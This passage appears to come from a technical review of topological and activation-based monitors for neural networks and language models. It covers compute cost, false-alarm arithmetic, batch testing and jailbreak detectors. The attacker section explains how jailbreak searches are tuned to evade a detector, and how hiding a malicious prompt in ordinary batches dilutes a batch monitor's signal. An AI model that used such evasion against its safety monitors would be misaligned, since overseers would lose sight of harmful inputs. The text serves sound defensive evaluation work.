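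*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) removes the mutual information term by assuming that the training path is stable, roughly meaning that it would change little if the training data changed slightly. However, the resulting bound shrinks more slowly as the number of examples grows. Researchers were still developing both approaches in 2026, when *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* described them as the basis of recent topological bounds.

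Simpler measures can also do about as well as the newer quantities. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) tested the sum of H0 lifetimes on diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The sum correlated very well with the generalisation gap, but a measure based on the size of the gradients, which training computes anyway, behaved almost identically. The paper concludes that the topology of the path affects generalisation, but the correlation doesn't establish this, because gradient size shows it too.

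### Choosing the right comparison

Rieck and colleagues compared neural persistence with simpler statistics. The clustering coefficient, a standard measure of how tightly a graph is connected, didn't separate well-trained classifiers from badly trained ones, and a stopping rule based on a norm of all the weights never triggered. They took the second result as a sign that neural persistence captures information otherwise hidden among the weights. They didn't test the variance of the weights, which was later found to capture almost all of that information, so beating one or two simple statistics is weak evidence that a task needs topology.

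Girrbach and colleagues found the right baseline by deriving what the score depends on. For the mean H0 death of an activation cloud, the same approach suggests comparing against the average nearest-neighbour distance. Both methods should also use the same preprocessing. Otherwise, an improvement from preprocessing, like the one from standardising layers, could be mistaken for a benefit of topology.

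Shuffling the values takes little compute and tests whether a barcode uses any structure at all. If the score stays the same, a statistic of the values alone should do as well. The later layers in Girrbach and colleagues' networks failed this test, but Fay and colleagues' neuron clouds passed it between neighbouring layers.

Training on random labels is a harder test because it changes what a network learns without changing its design. Such tests exposed failures of the persistent homology dimension but supported the link between loops and grokking.

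## What it would take to run a topological monitor

Controls such as shuffled weights and random labels can show that a barcode contains real information about a network. An operator also has to know what resources a monitor needs, how many false alarms it raises and whether an attacker can get around it. Lacombe and colleagues suggested comparing each day's scores with the usual ones, and Datta and colleagues outlined a way to detect unfamiliar batches, but both groups worked with stored benchmark data, as did Fay and colleagues and Bazarova and colleagues. None of the four groups reports a topological monitor in use on a running system, whereas developers already use linear probes as safety monitors.

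### Computing cost

Most of the time needed to compute Topological Uncertainty, the score for single images, goes to loading each layer into a topology library. On a laptop processor, the 2021 implementation took up to 0.9 seconds to load a layer with 784 inputs and 512 outputs, but only about 0.03 seconds to find the spanning tree. At that speed, a service with a million inputs a day would need about 11 such processors for this layer alone. If loading took no time, one processor could handle a day's inputs in about eight hours.

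Language models are much larger. The layer in this example has about 400,000 edges, while a square weight matrix for 4,096 neurons gives 16.8 million. At the same speed, finding a spanning tree for that many edges would take more than a second. A language model of this width has several matrices of that size or larger in every layer, and the monitor would have to compute new trees for every token it examined.

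For clouds of inputs, the amount of computation depends mainly on whether the monitor uses loops. A cloud of 4,096 prompts has 8.4 million pairs of points and 11.4 billion possible triangles. H0 requires only the pairs, but finding loops also involves the triangles that could fill them. In early work by Naitzat and colleagues, computing a single Betti number for a cloud of handwritten digits took between tens of seconds and 30 minutes, depending on the number of dimensions.

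*Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) describes a program that avoids most of this work. It recomputes parts of the complex when it needs them instead of storing everything, and it takes shortcuts for features that appear and disappear at the same threshold, like the loop that the outlier at (4,0) closed in the earlier example. In one test cloud of 2,000 points, all but 576 of nearly 1.4 million loops were of this kind. Ripser computed that cloud's barcodes on a desktop computer in 2.4 seconds, using about 97 megabytes of memory, while another program took 95 seconds and 8 gigabytes.

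*GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) introduced Ripser++, which moves much of the calculation to a graphics processor. *Computing and Learning on Combinatorial Data* (2025) reports that Ripser++ runs up to 20 to 30 times faster than Ripser. However, *TopInG* (2025), which uses barcodes while training networks on graphs, reports that computing them is still its bottleneck and that GPU versions are not yet satisfactory.

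Fay and colleagues used Ripser++ to compute barcodes for their language models. The five published layers of one model required 640 barcodes, each computed from 4,096 points. A monitor would need only one barcode per layer for each new batch, but it would have to wait for the batch to fill, which takes about six minutes at a million prompts a day and four days at a thousand. Unless the service delays its answers, the model will have responded to most of the prompts before the monitor can raise an alarm.

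TOHA, the hallucination detector, has no such delay because it judges one answer at a time. In a timing test on 16 answers from Mistral 7B, Bazarova and colleagues found that TOHA took about as long as the simple entropy baseline. One reason is that it uses at most ten of the model's 1,024 attention heads. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head's attention matrix has a million entries. Fast attention software usually avoids storing these matrices in full, so a detector that needs all of them requires considerably more memory.

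Other graph measures also become slow to compute on long texts. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) uses curvature, which describes how the connections around an edge are arranged. Computing it exactly takes time proportional to the number of tokens times the square of the average number of connections per token. If every token connects to every other, doubling the length of the text multiplies the time by eight. The detector therefore also uses an entropy measure whose computation time grows only in proportion to the length.

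### False alarms

Topological Uncertainty had an FPR95 of 25.4% for handwritten digits shown to a network trained on photographs. With a million inputs a day, 100 of them anomalous, such a monitor catches 95 anomalies and raises about 254,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

p · c / (p · c + (1 − p) · f)

where p is the share of inputs that are anomalous, c is the share of anomalies caught, and f is the false alarm rate. Here it comes to one alarm in about 2,700. If checking an alarm took ten seconds, the day's alarms would occupy 88 people for eight hours each.

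For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets this rate would take about 32,000 independent normal inputs without a single false alarm, because zero false alarms on n such inputs puts the true rate below about 3/n.

An operator could send the alarms to a slower, more accurate detector instead of to people. But at an FPR95 of 25.4%, the second detector would still have to examine about a quarter of all traffic. The first detector would save money only if it cost less than three quarters as much per input as the second, and it would miss five in every hundred anomalies.

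Batch tests produce fewer results, but each false alarm affects more inputs. A million prompts a day fill 244 batches of 4,096. With a false alarm rate of 1% per batch, the operator would see two or three false alarms a day, which would flag about 10,000 harmless prompts.

### Batches with only a few anomalies

The results from Datta and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many unfamiliar images a batch must contain before an alarm becomes likely. For batches of 150, the 95% intervals for the mean H0 lifetime had midpoints of 1.624 for normal test images and 2.366 for OOD images, and the normal interval ended at 1.719. If the mean of a mixed batch moves in a straight line between the midpoints, the share of OOD images needed to reach the upper end of the normal interval is

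(1.719 − 1.624) / (2.366 − 1.624) ≈ 13%

or about 19 of the 150 images. Even then, only about half of such batches would exceed the threshold, because the mean varies from batch to batch. To catch 95% of abnormal batches, the share would have to be about 24%, or 35 images.

When 1% of images are out-of-distribution (OOD), the chance of an alarm rises only from 2.5% to about 3.5%. If 100 OOD images were scattered among a million, nearly every batch would contain none or one, and the monitor would raise about 170 false alarms a day with almost no ability to detect the OOD images.

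The straight-line assumption could be wrong in either direction. When OOD images are few, most attach to the spanning tree through a normal image. They raise the mean less than estimated if they lie close to a familiar class, and more if they lie far from every class.

With a larger batch, the monitor can detect a smaller shift in the traffic, because random variation in the mean shrinks with the square root of the batch size. In a batch of 600, the mean would reach the threshold at an anomalous share of about 6%, if the gap between the two kinds of image stayed the same. That is 38 images, twice as many as before, so a larger batch is worse for finding a handful of anomalies.

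### An attacker who knows the detector

An operator who expects deliberate attacks has to assume that attackers will learn how the monitor works. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors of adversarial images, showing that a detector that catches standard attacks may still miss attacks designed to evade it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, found the same weakness in monitors of language models. They modified an automated jailbreak attack, which searches for wording that makes a model comply with a harmful request, so that it also favoured wording the detector would score as normal. One of their targets was HiddenDetect, which compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusals. The attack succeeded in 81% of attempts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, and HiddenDetect,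 with its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, caught almost none of them.

A test of this kind has to measure evasion and success together, since an attack may escape detection only because it has become too weak to work. Zhang and colleagues multiply the attack's success rate by the share of attacks that the detector misses, which gives 78% for Llama 2 and 90% for Vicuna. This product equals the share of attacks that both succeed and escape only if the detector is equally likely to catch successful and unsuccessful ones. Counting those attacks directly would avoid this assumption.

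The topological detectors have been tested only against attacks aimed at the classifier or at other defences. Nothing in the theory suggests that barcodes would resist attacks better than other scores. An attacker with access to the model can calculate how to lower an H0 score. Loops are harder to control because they can appear and vanish abruptly, but the attacker can also use trial and error.

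An attacker may be able to evade a batch monitor without knowing which statistic it uses. Batch monitors are weak on mixed batches, so the attacker can send one malicious prompt among a hundred ordinary ones. A realistic test would therefore let the attacker choose how often to attack as well as what to send.

### Activation monitors without topology

MTK, the detector Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps a fixed bank of reference prompts. In each layer, it records how highly harmless prompts rank among a new prompt's nearest neighbours. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless prompts, while jailbreaks start near openly malicious requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. An outlier detector trained only on harmless prompts flags unusual sequences of ranks, so MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks.

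On Llama 2 7B, MTK detected 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. On Vicuna, it detected 85% of jailbreaks from an attack designed to evade it. The same team designed the attack and the defence, so other attackers might evade MTK more often. At a 5% false alarm rate, MTK would flag about 50,000 of every million ordinary prompts.

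Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) also use nearest neighbours in *SALLIE*, but their detector needs many labels. For each of several layers, it calculates the share of a new input's neighbours that are malicious, then averages the shares. They trained it on about 65,000 labelled texts and images and used over 20,000 more to choose its settings. The best version reached an F1 of 87% on jailbreaks and prompt injections. GPT-4.1 mini reached 93% when prompted to classify the inputs directly, but it has to generate an answer for each one. For a text of 1,000 tokens, SALLIE took between 0.22 and 0.71 seconds, including the model's own processing of the text.

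Like an H0 barcode, these two detectors rely largely on which points lie close together, but they also use the identity of the neighbours. A barcode keeps only the lengths of the connections, so it can't distinguish a prompt close to harmless prompts from one equally close to malicious ones.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) use activations to block jailbreaks as well as detect them. They look for patterns that distinguish labelled jailbreaks from harmless prompts, estimate which layers show these patterns most strongly for a new prompt, and skip those layers while the model answers. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safeguards, this blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

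| Method | Unit | Reported result | Labelled examples of the problem | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological Uncertainty (Lacombe and colleagues) | One image | 95% of digits caught at 25.4% false alarms | None | About 0.9 seconds for one layer |
| Barcode classifier (Fay and colleagues) | 4,096 prompts | No errors | Batches of attacked prompts | One large barcode per layer |
| TOHA (Bazarova and colleagues) | One answer | AUC of 56% to 96% | 50 to 100 labelled answers, or none in one version | Close to the entropy baseline |
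| MTK (Zhang and colleagues) | One prompt | 95% caught at 5% false alarms | No jailbreaks | Neighbour search in each layer |
| SALLIE (Azov and colleagues) | One text or image | F1 of 87% | About 20,000 malicious inputs | 0.22 to 0.71 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
| Layer skipping (Kadali and Papalexakis) | One prompt | 78% blocked, 6% of harmless prompts disrupted | Labelled jailbreaks | Little beyond normal processing |

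The results can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks differ. But it is hard to argue for topology based on label requirements or speed alone, because MTK needs no jailbreak examples and SALLIE checks a 1,000-token text in under a second.

### A fair test

To compare a topological monitor with other monitors, researchers should split the data into separate pools for training, setting thresholds and testing before they draw batches. They should also reserve at least one kind of anomaly and one source of normal inputs for the final test. For example, they could train a prompt injection monitor on instructions hidden in web pages and test it on instructions hidden in emails.

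Researchers should compare methods on the same unit. If a barcode describes 4,096 prompts, they can average a linear probe's scores over the same 4,096. Testing on batches this large requires far more data than existing studies have used. The *TaskTracker* test set has about 62,000 prompts. If half are clean, they fill only seven non-overlapping batches, and a detector that raised no false alarms on those seven could still have a true false alarm rate of up to 35%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean batches, or 1.2 million prompts.

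The simple baselines should include text length or image brightness, the size of the activations, the average distance to the nearest neighbour, and the model's output confidence. If the topological method uses labelled anomalies, the comparison should also include a linear probe. All methods should use the same labels and preprocessing. For unsupervised scores such as confidence, the test should flag both unusually high and unusually low values.

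Researchers should choose a false alarm rate that an operator could tolerate, set each threshold using normal data alone, and leave it fixed for the test. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that gave at most 0.1% false alarms on their validation data, but the version of SALLIE built on Gemma 3 then flagged 6% of harmless texts in the test, which an AUC would not have shown. It also missed all 140 attacks from one source, though the version built on Phi-3.5 caught them all. An average over all sources would have hidden this failure.

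Researchers should then test the same fixed thresholds on batches in which 0.1%, 1% and 10% of inputs are anomalous, and after that against attackers who know how the detector works. Timings should include extracting the activations and waiting for a batch to fill. Researchers should also publish every method's score for each test case, because overall detection rates don't show whether two methods catch different anomalies. A barcode-based detector that catches fewer anomalies than a linear probe could still be worth running alongside it if it catches some that the probe misses.
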